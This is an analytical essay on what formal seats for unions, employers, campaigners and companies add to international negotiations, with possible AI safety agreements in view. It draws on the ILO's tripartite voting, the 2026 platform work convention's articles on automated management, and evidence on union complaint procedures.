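# Who should have a formal seat when states negotiate international AI agreements

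## What a formal seat is and how its effects are measured

A formal seat is a role in an international body that the body's rules guarantee to people who do not represent a government, such as trade unionists, employers, campaigners or scientists. States sign treaties and are responsible for keeping them, and for most of the twentieth century they shared little of that work. In *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations*, Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues (2014) examined the written rules of 298 councils, committees and secretariats in 50 organizations from 1950 to 2010. Outsiders had little access until about 1990, after which their access grew strongly. In 2010, 86 of these bodies still admitted no outsiders, including the Executive Board of the International Monetary Fund.

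Suppose a group of states is drafting a rule that developers must test their most capable AI systems for dangerous abilities before release. A federation of trade unions asks for a place in the talks because its members will work with these systems and some help build them. A campaign group also asks, arguing that the public bears the risk. So does an AI company, which would have to run the tests and knows more about them than most ministries do. The states could admit all three on very different terms, and the terms for outsiders in AI talks have varied since 2023.

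### Roles from strongest to weakest

| Role | What its holder can do |
|---|---|
| Vote | Help to decide. Under a majority rule the holder is one voice among many; under a consensus rule, where any objection stops a decision, the holder can block. |
| Seat without a vote | Attend as an observer, speak and suggest wording, with no power to block. |
| Complaint right | Bring an alleged breach before the body, which must then examine it. |
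| Right to nominate committee members | Put forward candidates for the committee that judges whether states comply. |
| Monitoring | Collect evidence about a state's conduct and hand it to the body, which may or may not act on it. |
| Attendance | Watch public sessions, receive the papers and perhaps send in a written statement. |

This order is based on formal power over the body's decisions, and other orders are defensible. Tallberg and colleagues score depth of access out of four, giving four to both a vote and a right to lodge a legal complaint, three to speaking at meetings, two to consultations and one to only watching. A complaint can oblige a government to explain itself, which a losing vote cannot. But a complaint comes after the states have settled the rule, so a union that can only complain has to work with the wording they chose.

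A recent case shows how much a vote matters while a treaty's wording is still open. In the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, workers' and employers' delegates vote on new treaties alongside governments. In June 2026 its conference adopted a convention on work through digital platforms. In *Workers' rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference* (2026), the global union federation IndustriALL welcomed the convention as a precedent for the debate on AI at work. Several campaign groups wanted binding limits on data extraction and the surveillance of workers. They had no vote, and made their case beforehand in a collective declaration, set out in IT for Change's *Joint Statement on the ILO Convention on decent work*.

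Among participants without a vote, the same label can mean different rights. The Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep diamonds that finance rebel wars off the market, gives industry and civil society regular seats without votes and calls them observers. Observers at the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) have fewer rights. ECOSOC's *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996) reserves "participation without vote" for states outside the Council and for UN agencies, and gives non-governmental organizations consultation instead. Their representatives may sit as observers at public meetings, and the secretariat circulates their written statements in full up to 2,000 words, or 500 for groups with a narrower field. A few may make one oral statement if the Council approves.

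It also matters who can take a role away. Tallberg and colleagues build this into their index:

access = (depth + range) × permanence × codification

Range runs from 1, for a few named groups, to 4, for anybody interested. Permanence is 1 for a standing right and 0.5 for a case-by-case invitation. Codification is 1.5 for a right in the treaty itself, 1 for one in a later decision of the members and 0.5 for one that officials granted. The right to make statements at the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) has a depth of 3 and a range of 2, and it is a standing right based on a resolution, so it scores (3 + 2) × 1 × 1 = 5. The same right would score 7.5 in a treaty and 2.5 if officials had granted it. The researchers chose these weights themselves, but the worry behind them is real. Under the ECOSOC resolution, member states alone can grant or withdraw consultative status, and an outspoken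 group is likely to annoy them.

States have consistently given outsiders the least access to decision-making bodies and the most access to bodies that monitor compliance, although Tallberg and colleagues expected governments to guard both. They explain the openness of monitoring bodies by need, because outsiders hold information about violations that the organization cannot easily get. By subject, human rights bodies were the most open in 2010, and finance and security bodies the least. An AI safety agreement, meaning one among states that limits or supervises advanced AI to prevent severe harm, would probably resemble a security agreement more than a human rights one.

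The roles also depend on one another, so it is hard to attribute a result to any one of them. Romano (1996), in *The ILO System of Supervision and Compliance Control*, found that workers' organizations had started most of the ILO's special procedures against particular states, and judged that supervision would be much weaker without them. But these organizations also vote on the standards, and Romano doubted that an environmental treaty could copy their role in supervision without their other roles.

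### Four things a seat might change

A speed limit illustrates four different outcomes. Suppose national law requires towns to limit traffic near schools to 30 kilometres an hour. A town complies on paper if it passes the by-law and puts up the signs. There is compliance in practice if drivers near the school slow to 30. The limit is effective if fewer children are injured, and legitimate if residents, including those who would like to drive faster, believe the council has the right to set it.

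Any of these can occur without the others. Drivers may ignore the signs, or keep to 30 only because the road is jammed. They may all slow down while children still get hurt because parked lorries block the view. The council may hold a well-run public meeting that improves everyone's opinion of it but changes nobody's driving. The standing suspicion about formal seats is that they likewise improve people's opinion of a negotiation without changing anyone's behaviour.

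In *International Monitoring and Labor Rights*, Ma (2025) distinguishes workers' rights on paper, meaning reforms to statutes, regulations and procedures, from workers' rights in practice, meaning how officials and employers treat workers from day to day. In *The legitimacy and legitimation of international organizations*, Tallberg and Zürn define legitimacy much as above, as the belief that an organization exercises its authority appropriately. Legitimacy in this sense depends on what people think, so an organization can have a lot of it while achieving very little.

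Compliance with a rule is a less reliable sign of its effectiveness than one would expect. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala 2000) gives the example of the international whaling treaties, which for most of their history set catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Official figures showed nearly perfect compliance, though the Soviet Union was later found to have falsified its own, and the quotas changed almost nothing. Los Angeles, by contrast, broke federal smog limits on as many as 180 days a year in the late 1980s and on an estimated fewer than sixty by 1999, so its air was much better even though it was still in breach. Raustiala uses a narrower test of effectiveness, whether a rule produces the desired change in behaviour, because many other causes affect whether the underlying problem goes away.

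Some scholars concluded from cases like these that researchers should stop measuring compliance. Putnam (2019) calls that an over-correction that makes it harder to see how law affects behaviour. That seems right for AI, where one state's breach could matter a great deal even if the others complied.

### How a body learns of breaches

An international body can check every state on a schedule or wait for someone to report a problem. McCubbins and Schwartz named these methods "police patrols" and "fire alarms" in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), a study of the US Congress, and researchers who study international organizations adopted the terms.

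In police-patrol monitoring, governments file reports at fixed intervals, and experts read them, ask for more information where answers are incomplete and publish their findings. Some systems of this type also include inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with the nuclear material that states declare. In fire-alarm monitoring, a union, a victim or a campaign group alleges a specific breach, and the monitoring body puts the allegation to the government. The International Labour Organization (ILO) does both. It routinely reviews states' reports, and one of its committees takes complaints about trade union rights.

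Patrols need more staff and money than alarms. Ma suggests that states accept this where one country's violation endangers the others, as with nuclear weapons, and that human rights bodies rely on alarms because they are short of funds and the abuse they deal with rarely harms other states. A patrol without inspectors depends on what the government chose to write down, so the improvement a government can most easily prove is a new law. An alarm depends on someone who knows about the breach, can reach the body and is not too frightened to try. If a developer skipped its safety tests, it might not have harmed anyone yet, and only people it pays could raise the alarm.

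### How outsiders could help or harm

The best-supported way for outsiders to raise compliance is by supplying information. A union, for example, knows whether inspectors actually visit the factory, which governments are not eager to report. Ma argues that such groups also have reason to be accurate, because their influence depends on their reputation. To have much effect, the information must be new, or at least hard to get elsewhere, and it must reach an audience that cares and has some influence over the government concerned.

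Often that audience is at home. Campaigners can take an international finding to their own courts, newspapers and parliament, where a minister may have more to lose than in Geneva. This works best in countries with free courts and a free press, which are often not the countries where compliance is worst.

A formal seat could help by giving participants a sense of ownership of the rule, though this is the most speculative of its possible benefits. Employers who argued over a standard and then voted for it may find it awkward to lobby against it later, and they can warn the drafters early about clauses that no firm could carry out. Legitimacy might improve compliance as well as publicity, if people follow rules more readily when they think the process was fair.

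A formal seat can also do harm through some of the same channels. An outsider with a vote under a consensus rule can stop a decision, and one without a vote can still help a reluctant government dilute it. Compliance figures may not reflect this obstruction, or may even improve because of it. If the AI company in the example persuades the states to require only the tests it already runs, every developer like it will comply, but the requirement will not make anyone safer.

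Capture can go in either direction. A company may steer the body towards its own interests, or the body may win over its critics by giving them accreditation and a seat. Tallberg and colleagues cite research that interprets the opening of the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization in the 1990s partly as an attempt to reduce opposition by co-opting hostile groups. Governments can also send groups loyal to them, which is presumably one reason the ECOSOC resolution requires organizations to declare any government money they receive.

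Outsiders may also make talks less candid. Governments may prefer to propose compromises in private, and if the official meeting is full of outsiders, they can negotiate elsewhere. The problem would be more serious for AI, since a frank discussion of what a dangerous model can do may contain information that participants should not spread.

### Why raw comparisons mislead

A simple comparison of states that admit outsiders with states that do not does not isolate the effect of a seat, because states choose whether to admit outsiders, and those that do already differ from the rest. Tallberg and colleagues found that organizations with more democratic members give outsiders more access, and democracies tend to treat unions better regardless of what an international body does.

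An invented example shows the size of the error. Twenty states each have a score from 0 to 100 for how well workers fare in practice. Ten gave unions a seat on a national labour board five years ago, and the other ten did not.

| Invented figures | Average score before the seats | Average score now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten states that admitted unions | 64 | 70 | +6 |
| Ten states that did not | 48 | 50 | +2 |
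| Gap between the groups | 16 | 20 | +4 |

The two groups' scores now differ by 20 points, but 16 of those points were there before any union had a seat, so the figures support an effect of at most 4 points. Even that assumes that both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without the seats. If a reforming government came to power in several of the ten states, and both invited the unions and hired more labour inspectors, some of the 4 points are due to the inspectors. The estimate can also be too low, if governments concede a seat only because conditions have become scandalous.

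Researchers can partly correct for these problems. Ma compares two monitoring procedures inside one organization, so that differences between organizations cannot explain the result, and repeats the analysis without the countries that protect workers best. Any such study must estimate what would have happened otherwise, but Raustiala notes that natural experiments, in which only one factor changes, are rare.

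Complaint counts can also mislead as a measure of breaches, because strong unions notice more breaches and are more willing to file complaints. A country's record can therefore look worse when outside groups are monitoring it well.

States choose their rules as well as their partners, so treaties may have good compliance records because they ask little that states would not have done anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, compare this to a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because a district that cut them has no more wrong notes at its concerts. The orchestras had probably switched to easier pieces. In the trade model used by Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, and each can punish cheating by going back to them. A 5 percent cut holds if the punishment lasts two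 periods, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. An agreement that made states hold back their own AI developers would be demanding, so a good record for formal seats under undemanding treaties is weak evidence about how they would work under it.

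## Workers' and employers' votes in the International Labour Organization

The ILO has the longest record of outsiders voting on treaties, going back to 1919. Its tripartite structure of governments, employers and workers is rare. La Hovary (2015), in *A Challenging Ménage à Trois?*, cites two legal scholars who think it is too unusual to teach much about international law-making in general. That may be too pessimistic, since the ILO's voting records at least show how outsiders use their votes.

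### Why workers and employers got votes in 1919

Before the First World War, states made labour treaties without outsiders. A 1906 conference adopted one on night work by women and another that banned white phosphorus in match-making. According to Boockmann's *Decision-Making on ILO Conventions and Recommendations*, the economic reason for such treaties was that a country that improved working conditions on its own would raise its costs and lose markets to countries that did not.

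This explains why states wanted common rules, but not why they let anyone else vote on them. La Hovary attributes that decision to fear of revolution. The Bolsheviks had taken power in Russia, and there were strikes all over Europe, even in countries the war had spared. An organization meant as an alternative to Bolshevism could hardly offer workers only an advisory role.

The founders also disagreed about how binding the treaties should be. France and Italy wanted conventions that would bind every member once a large enough majority had adopted them, while the United States wanted non-binding texts. They compromised on conventions that need a two-thirds majority for adoption and bind only the states that ratify them. Governments could therefore refuse to ratify a convention even though they shared control over its wording, which probably made them more willing to give workers and employers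 votes.

### Who picks the delegates

Each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual conference, and each delegate votes individually. The government nominates all four, but the ILO's constitution requires it to choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organizations, "if such organizations exist".

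In 1922 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, gave an opinion on that clause. The Dutch government had chosen a candidate supported by three smaller union federations over the candidate of the largest federation. The three together had more members than the largest, and the court accepted the choice.

A government that wants a docile worker delegate can nominate someone from a union it controls. Other delegates and unions can object, and a tripartite Credentials Committee examines the objection, but the conference can exclude a delegate only by a two-thirds vote. The committee receives many objections, but La Hovary reports that by 2015 only Myanmar's worker delegates had lost their places. According to La Hovary, the committee emphasizes universality, which in practice means keeping every country represented. In 2026 the committee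 had questions about the official delegation from Belarus, according to IndustriALL. Belarus had dissolved its independent unions four years earlier.

If a state sends a worker delegate without an employer delegate, or the reverse, the delegate who attends automatically loses the right to vote, so a government gains nothing by sending only the friendlier of the two.

Boockmann's voting data suggest that employers' delegates from the Eastern bloc, who managed state enterprises, voted as their governments wished. No delegate from an Eastern bloc country voted against a convention between 1960 and 1989. Worker delegates from other countries almost never did so either, but employers' delegates as a group cast roughly a tenth of their votes against.

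### What the voting rule allows

A convention needs two thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. If every delegate from all 187 member states voted for or against, there would be 748 votes: 374 from governments, 187 from employers and 187 from workers. A convention would then need 499 votes, so governments could not pass one alone. Blocking one would take 250 votes, so employers would need 63 more from governments or workers.

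The drafting committees, which write most of the text, follow a different rule. The three groups have equal total weight, however many members each one sends, and a simple majority decides. If everyone votes, with all the workers for a text and all the employers against it, the text passes when more than half of the governments support it.

| Stage | What the employers do | Government support the workers need |
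|---|---|---|
| Drafting committee | Vote against | More than half |
| Final vote | Vote against | 312 of 374 votes (83 percent) |
| Final vote | Abstain | 187 of 374 votes (50 percent) |

Workers can therefore win every point in committee with the support of only a bare majority of governments and then lose the whole convention, so they have a strong reason to settle with the employers before the final vote. Abstaining is also a much weaker protest than voting no, unless so many delegates abstain that the vote is invalid. Under the rules Boockmann describes, the votes for and against had to add up to at least half the number of delegates attending. Two non-binding recommendations failed in the early 1960s because they fell short of that total.

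No convention failed at the final vote between 1960 and 1997. About 90 percent of the recorded votes were in favour until the 1980s, and about 80 percent in the 1990s. Most of the opposition came from employers, and most of it concerned working conditions such as hours and part-time work. The committees were far more divided, holding 3,026 votes on the conventions and recommendations of those years, about 24 per committee. Delegates seem to have disputed the wording and then mostly accepted the result.

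### What governments do after the vote

Governments often vote for conventions that they never ratify. Boockmann estimated that, among states that had been members throughout, the probability of having ratified a given convention was 16.6 percent ten years after its adoption and 25.3 percent after 25 years, with large differences between subjects and between groups of countries. Every government must at least put a new convention before its parliament, normally within a year. A 1977 ILO report found that fewer than half of governments fully met this duty.

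The legal scholar Anne Peters has blamed tripartite voting for the low ratification rate of ILO conventions. La Hovary thinks the subject matter is the more likely cause, because governments disagree deeply about how far to regulate labour markets. Tripartite voting may still contribute, because it is part of the reason states must ratify a convention whole. Most delegates have held that a government should not unilaterally change a text that employers and workers helped to write. A government that cannot accept one article therefore cannot ratify the convention, unless the convention itself offers a choice.

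These figures cannot settle the dispute because they do not compare the ILO with a similar body in which only governments vote. A ratification also does not prove that anything changed, because the states that ratify a convention are often those whose laws already came close to meeting it. Boockmann also found that when the ILO's experts criticize how a state applies a convention, they usually have to repeat the criticism in later years.

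### One convention without the employers and one with them

The Home Work Convention of 1996 covers people who do paid work at home for a company, such as sewing garments, and commits states to promoting their equal treatment with other wage earners. The employers' group opposed a binding treaty. In the final vote, 246 delegates voted for it, 14 voted against, and 152, including most of the employers, abstained. It passed easily because abstentions did not count. If the abstainers had voted no, it would have had 60 percent and failed. Some thirty years later, only about a dozen states have ratified it, well below the average that Boockmann found after 25 years.

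Ten years later the ILO adopted the Maritime Labour Convention by 314 votes to none, with 4 abstentions. Shipowners, seafarers' unions and governments had negotiated it together over several years. It merged dozens of older standards on matters such as seafarers' hours, pay and accommodation. More than a hundred states have ratified it, and their ships make up over nine tenths of the world's merchant tonnage.

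The maritime convention also gives shipowners and seafarers a role after adoption, through a Special Tripartite Committee that can amend the convention's technical code. An amendment needs two thirds of the committee's votes, including at least half of the votes of each group, so governments, shipowners or seafarers can each block it. If the conference then approves the amendment, it takes effect for states that have already ratified the convention unless more than 40 percent of them, with at least 40 percent of their combined tonnage, object within two years. The first amendments, in 2014, required shipowners to have insurance or similar cover for seafarers they abandon in a foreign port.

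Inspectors in foreign ports do much of the enforcement. Larger ships on international voyages carry a certificate from the state whose flag they fly. Inspectors in any ratifying state's ports can check it, investigate further if something seems wrong, and detain the ship in serious cases. Seafarers can also complain to them directly. Ratifying states must not treat ships from non-ratifying states more leniently, so a government gains little for its shipowners by not ratifying.

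The employers' support probably does not explain the whole difference between the two conventions, because shipping was a much easier case. A country's inspectors can board foreign ships that visit its ports, but they cannot inspect kitchens abroad. Established shipowners also wanted the rules to bind cheaper competitors, the same economic argument made in 1919, and many states had already ratified some of the older standards. The safer conclusion is that employers who reject a text usually cannot stop its adoption but may discourage its ratification, since governments hear from the same employers at home.

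### The platform work convention of 2026

Software often assigns jobs, sets pay and closes accounts for delivery riders, drivers and online freelancers, so the convention on their work is the ILO's first real test on automated management. A meeting of government, employer and worker experts ended without conclusions in 2022, according to Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*. In 2023 the ILO's Governing Body put the subject on the conference agenda despite fierce opposition from employers. Employers hold only 14 of the body's 56 votes, so workers, who also hold 14, can outvote them with support from 15 of the 28 governments.

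The first dispute at the 2025 conference was whether the rules should be binding. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Commits to International Standards on Gig Work* (2025) records that the workers and most governments were in favour, while the employers and some governments, including the United States, India and Switzerland, were against. The vote was 1,480 to 1,064, according to *Is This a Giant Leap in the Making?* (2025), a report by CICOPA, an international federation of cooperatives. A full conference cannot cast more than 748 votes, so these must be the weighted votes of the drafting committee.

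The weighted figures give a rough idea of how governments voted. They total 2,544, or 848 for each group. If every worker voted yes, every employer voted no and nobody abstained, governments split 632 to 216 in favour, or about three to one. That was enough in committee, but the same split in a final vote with full attendance would have produced about 466 votes, about 33 short of the 499 needed. The workers therefore needed the support of more governments or some employers.

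By the end of the 2025 conference, the committee had dealt with only about 15 percent of the text. Much of the rest came from a private deal in 2026. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) describes how the employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated several of the hardest articles, including two of the three on automated systems, in the presence of the committee's chair. De Stefano, a labour lawyer, was assisting the workers' group at the time.

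Governments were unhappy to receive a finished bargain. In their closing statement, *ILC114* (2026), the EU and its member states called it a "fait accompli" and said that it must not set a precedent, because governments would have to ratify and carry out the result. They supported the convention anyway. The conference then ran out of time for the recommendation, which was to give detailed guidance, and referred it to the Governing Body's November 2026 session.

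On 12 June 2026 the conference adopted the convention by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* lists China, Japan, Germany, France and South Africa among the governments in favour, the United States and New Zealand among those against, and Britain and India among those that abstained. These accounts don't break the vote down by group, but the total shows that at most eight employers voted against a treaty that their group had opposed in 2025. A majority of employers from Asia and the Pacific voted for it, according to the region's trade union confederation, ITUC-Asia Pacific (2026).

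| Convention | For | Against | Abstained | Ratifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Work, 1996 | 246 | 14 | 152 | About a dozen |
| Maritime Labour, 2006 | 314 | 0 | 4 | More than 100 |
| Platform work, 2026 | 406 | 8 | 36 | Not yet in force |

Three articles of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) deal with automated management. Article 13 requires states to make platforms tell workers and their representatives, before the work starts, which automated systems monitor workers or make decisions about them, and how far these systems affect their conditions. Article 14 requires states to ensure "responsible use" of the systems, consistent with fundamental rights at work such as the freedom to organize. Article 15 entitles workers to request a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm them. They can also ask for a review, "as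 appropriate", if a system withholds their pay or closes their account. Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement" in both the explanation and the review.

The convention will bind only the states that ratify it, and will come into force twelve months after two have done so. Even if two had ratified it at once, it could not have come into force before June 2027. BWI's *Mauritius*, a notice from the international federation of building workers' unions, reports that in September 2026 unions in Mauritius were still lobbying their labour minister to ratify it.

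The workers' votes may have mattered most early in the making of rules on AI at work, when they helped to put the subject on the agenda and then to make the rules binding, both against the employers' wishes. The votes had less effect on how demanding the rules were. All three articles concern information, procedure and existing rights, and none forbids a particular kind of system.

The convention also covers only platforms, although ordinary firms use similar software. A 2025 survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covered 6,047 managers. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, 90 percent of the managers in the United States worked in firms with at least one automated management tool, as did an average of 79 percent in the European countries surveyed.

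The text may also age quickly. In 2025 employers worked to keep out clauses that would allow frequent revisions, according to *International Labour Conference 2025* by the World Employment Confederation, the trade body for employment agencies. The final convention has no equivalent of the maritime committee. To update it, the conference would have to adopt a new convention, and states would have to ratify again. This matters more for rules on software, which changes quickly, than for rules on the minimum size of a ship's cabin.

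### Who is missing, and what bargaining costs

The worker delegate votes on rules for all workers, but in most countries unions organize only a minority of them, and very few of those who work informally, without registration or a proper contract. Human Rights Watch points out that platform workers often cannot form recognized unions, and that the first round of negotiations excluded some of their groups for this reason. Albert Thomas, the ILO's first director, tried and failed to give cooperatives a formal role in the 1920s, and La Hovary lists later attempts by his successors to widen the membership, which also failed.

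Organized workers have negotiated on behalf of other workers. Unions fought for the platform convention to cover the informal economy and the self-employed, and it does. Some groups outside the traditional unions also took part in the 2025 talks. IDWF's *Our Struggle Pays Off* describes how two leaders of the international domestic workers' federation spoke in the committee on behalf of cleaners and carers who find work through apps. CICOPA's secretary general spoke for cooperatives. But these groups still had no vote of their own, and freelancers who would rather stay self-employed may not feel that unions speak for them.

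Another reply is that the alternatives to unions are not obviously more representative. Unions have members who pay dues and can vote their leaders out, and other unions can challenge a delegate's credentials. A campaign group that claimed to speak for informal workers would be harder to check. This is a good argument for keeping unions involved, but a weaker one for giving them all the workers' votes.

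There is better evidence for the complaint that bargaining dilutes texts. The article in Labour Review goes through the convention clause by clause and counts Article 13 as a win for workers but Articles 14 and 15 as losses. Earlier drafts of Article 14 put a direct duty on platforms not to infringe workers' rights, but the final version puts a looser duty on states. The final Article 15 dropped the role of workers' organizations, so each worker must ask alone, and replaced human review with human "involvement". Articles 14 and 15 both came out of the private negotiations.

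De Stefano reads the same words more generously, arguing that Article 15 must mean a person can examine the case and reverse the outcome, because a machine repeating its own decision with the same data would not be a review. A national court might agree. But De Stefano also notes that the closed-door talks left less of a record of what the negotiators intended, which will make such readings harder to prove.

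Whether the workers could have won a stronger text depended on votes as well as principle. On the 2025 figures, a convention opposed by every employer and a quarter of governments would have failed at the final vote. The support of a few more governments might have been enough to pass it, but it could then have met the same fate as the Home Work Convention. The workers accepted weaker wording in return for the employers' support. If many states ratify the platform convention because it requires so little of them, its ratification count will look like the maritime convention's but won't show whether a driver who loses an account can get a person to look at the case.

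## Complaints by unions in the International Labour Organization

The ILO relies mainly on two committees to find out whether officials and employers follow the conventions their state has ratified. The Committee of Experts reviews governments' reports on themselves, and the Committee on Freedom of Association examines complaints, most of them from unions. Both committees deal with the right to organize and have worked for more than seventy years, so comparing them is one of the few ways to see what a right to complain adds.

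### Two committees

The Committee of Experts dates from 1926. Its 20 members are lawyers whom the Governing Body, the ILO's executive, appoints to serve as individuals. Governments report to them every three years on the "fundamental" conventions they have ratified and every six years on most others. A government reporting on Convention 87, which protects the right to form and join unions, is asked to list the laws that put each article into effect, supply important court rulings and describe what else it has done to apply the convention.

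If an answer is incomplete or raises a technical point, the experts send the government a "direct request". If they see a serious problem, they publish an "observation" in their annual report. A committee of government, employer and worker delegates then picks some of these observations for public discussion at the annual conference.

Unions can contribute to this procedure. The form asks governments which workers' and employers' organizations received a copy and what they said about it. According to the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the experts also consider information that unions and employers' associations submit. Ma considers this channel very narrow because only nationally representative organizations qualify and governments have a lot of control over the consultation. Governments therefore write most of the file.

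The Governing Body created the Committee on Freedom of Association in 1951 to sift complaints for another commission, but the committee soon handled most of them itself. It has 18 members, six from each of the three groups on the Governing Body, who also serve as individuals. A complaint goes through four steps:

1. A union, an employers' organization or another government alleges that a state has violated the freedom to organize. It does not need the accused government's consent. Where the state controls the national unions, the committee accepts complaints from local ones.
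2. If the complaint is eligible, the committee asks the government for its reply and seeks more information from both sides.
3. The committee, which meets three times a year, examines the case and reports on it, often about once a year while it remains open.
4. If it finds a violation, it recommends remedies to the Governing Body, which can ask the government to report on what it has done about them.

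The average case lasts two to three years. The committee has received more than 3,000 complaints and closed fewer than 5 percent of them for lack of evidence. Ma takes this as a sign that complainants are careful, though it may also mean that the committee requires little proof.

The committee accepts complaints even against states that have ratified neither of the conventions on union rights. Membership of the ILO is enough, because its constitution commits members to freedom of association. The other procedures apply only to conventions that the state has ratified.

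| Procedure | Who can start it | Must the state have ratified? | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Nobody, as it follows a schedule | Yes | Committee of Experts, then a conference committee of all three groups |
| Complaint about union rights | Unions, employers' organizations, governments | No | Committee on Freedom of Association |
| Representation (Article 24) | Unions, employers' organizations | Yes | Three Governing Body members, one from each group |
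| Complaint (Article 26) | Another ratifying state, a conference delegate, or the Governing Body | Yes | A commission of inquiry |

### A complaint against China

In June 1989 the Chinese army crushed the protest movement in Beijing, and the authorities arrested workers who had organized independently of the official unions. Within weeks the International Confederation of Free Trade Unions, then the largest global union federation, complained to the ILO. China had ratified neither convention on union rights and had begun sending delegates to the ILO only in 1983, but the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association accepted the complaint as case 1500.

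In its first reply, in September 1989, the Chinese government called the complaint unfounded and an intervention in its internal affairs. The following April Zhang Wei, the labour ministry's director of foreign affairs, wrote that the committee had made "utterly unjustifiable requests". But Zhang privately kept asking ILO staff what to do about the case. Ma, who found the correspondence in the ILO's archive, reports that ILO officials in Beijing advised the ministry to answer as fully as possible, because the committee would otherwise reach its conclusions without hearing the government's side.

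By the time the case closed in 1992, the government had supplied the names of more than 100 labour activists and the charges against them. Foreign observers had never had such a list before. Human Rights Watch and the union federation obtained it, and it soon reached other governments. Ma, citing an ILO report, writes that the list played an important part in the release of many activists.

It is hard to say how large that part was, because Western governments had also imposed sanctions after the killings and the US Congress was debating every year whether to renew China's trade privileges. The complaint's clearest result was the list, which a routine government report would be unlikely to contain.

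A later complaint, filed in 1992, challenged a new law that allowed only a single union federation. China defended that system, but for the first time it gave the committee documents on its domestic legislation, and its 1994 labour law recognized some collective rights. Its replies also grew more polite. In 2018, the government answered a complaint about the arrest of labour activists by reporting that it had investigated and found no cruel treatment. Ma sees these exchanges as growing compliance. They could equally show that the government was learning to write better replies, and China still allows only one union federation.

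### Ma's comparison of the two procedures

Ma tested whether such cases have an overall effect across countries, using data on 177 states from 1985 to 2012. Ma measured the outcome with an index of workers' collective rights that other researchers built from the US State Department's human rights reports, the ILO's reports and an annual survey of violations by the international union federation. For each of 37 types of violation, coders recorded whether the sources mentioned at least one instance in a given country and year. The types have different weights, and higher totals mean better protection.

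Twenty-one items concern the law, such as a general ban on unions (weight 10) or a rule that workers need official permission to form one (1.5). The other sixteen concern practice, such as the murder or disappearance of union members (2) or dismissal for union activity (1.5). One murder in a year lowers the score as much as fifty would, so a government that reduces violence without ending it does not improve its score.

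Expert review begins when a state ratifies a convention, so Ma used ratification of both union conventions, numbers 87 and 98, to stand for it. Twenty-three states completed that step during the period. Ma matched them with states that had not done so but had similar incomes, trade, political systems and human rights records, and then compared the changes:

effect = average over ratifying states of (change in the state's score − average change in its matched states' scores)

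Law scores improved more in the ratifying states, by an amount that Ma compares to abolishing a rule that bars industrial workers from unions. The gain was statistically clear for about four years. After that the estimate stayed positive but was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, perhaps because governments that had already rewritten their laws had little left to change. Scores for practice hardly moved, though with only 23 states Ma's method could have missed a modest improvement.

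Cambodia is Ma's main example. It ratified both conventions in 1999, a few months after a textile agreement with the United States that offered larger import quotas if labour conditions improved. Ma compared it with a weighted blend of states that had ratified neither. After 1999, Cambodia's law score was on average 6.76 points higher than the blend's, but its practice score was not clearly different. ILO staff had helped write the new labour law, and in 2001 they drafted two decrees that the government issued with few changes.

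The quotas might explain all of this. Ma answers that Canada and Mexico did not improve their laws after the North American Free Trade Agreement, which also had labour provisions. But that agreement had no bonus quotas, so the comparison does not show what Cambodia would have done if it had received the American offer without the ILO's review.

For complaints, Ma used a regression, because states attract different numbers of them every year:

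change in score = β × (committee reports on the state in the previous year) + controls + country effect + year effect + error

The coefficient β is the extra improvement that accompanies one more report. The country effect removes any steady trend specific to one country, and the year effect removes any change common to all countries in a given year.

| Version | β for law | β for practice | Observations |
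|---|---|---|---|
| No controls, 1985–2012 | 0.027 (not significant) | 0.118 | 2,756 |
| With controls, 1985–2002 | 0.151 | 0.126 | 1,398 |
| With controls, 1985–2012 | 0.070 | 0.113 | 1,790 |

These numbers are small compared with scores that reached 28.5 for law and 27.5 for practice, but they add up. The average state faced about six complaints in the period, and at three reports per complaint, the resulting 18 reports would add about 1.3 points for law and 2.0 for practice. Ending a rule that workers need permission to form a union adds 1.5 points, as does ending the practice of hiring only workers who are not in a union. Ma's estimates therefore amount to roughly one reform in law and one in practice per country in 28 years.

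The result for practice is also steadier than the result for law, which disappears without the controls. Adding the controls removes about a third of the observations, so the difference may depend on which countries remain in the sample.

### How far to trust the result

The index partly overlaps with what Ma is testing, because ILO reports are one of the index's three sources. Ma therefore removed every violation that only the ILO had recorded and ran the regressions again. The estimates remained positive. In the text of the working paper, Ma calls the new result for practice significant only at the 10 percent level, but the appendix table marks it as significant at 1 percent. The index also still included the union federation's survey, and that federation files complaints itself, including the one about China in 1989.

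A more serious problem is that unions complain when things are unusually bad. An unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one whatever the ILO does, so in a regression that recovery can look like the effect of a report. The error would affect estimates for practice more than those for law, because arrests and dismissals rise and fall while statutes change slowly. Ma's results held when the countries with the best protections were excluded and, separately, when Latin America, which attracts the most complaints, was excluded, but neither test deals with recovery from a bad year.

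Ma also estimated that a hidden cause would have to explain more than 36 percent of the leftover variation for law, and 47 percent for practice, to erase the findings. These thresholds look far too high for the figures in Ma's table. The estimate for practice is 2.9 times its standard error and comes from 1,790 observations. By the standard formula for this test, a hidden cause could erase it by explaining about 7 percent of the leftover variation in both complaint reports and practice. For law the figure is about 5 percent. A change of government could plausibly explain that much.

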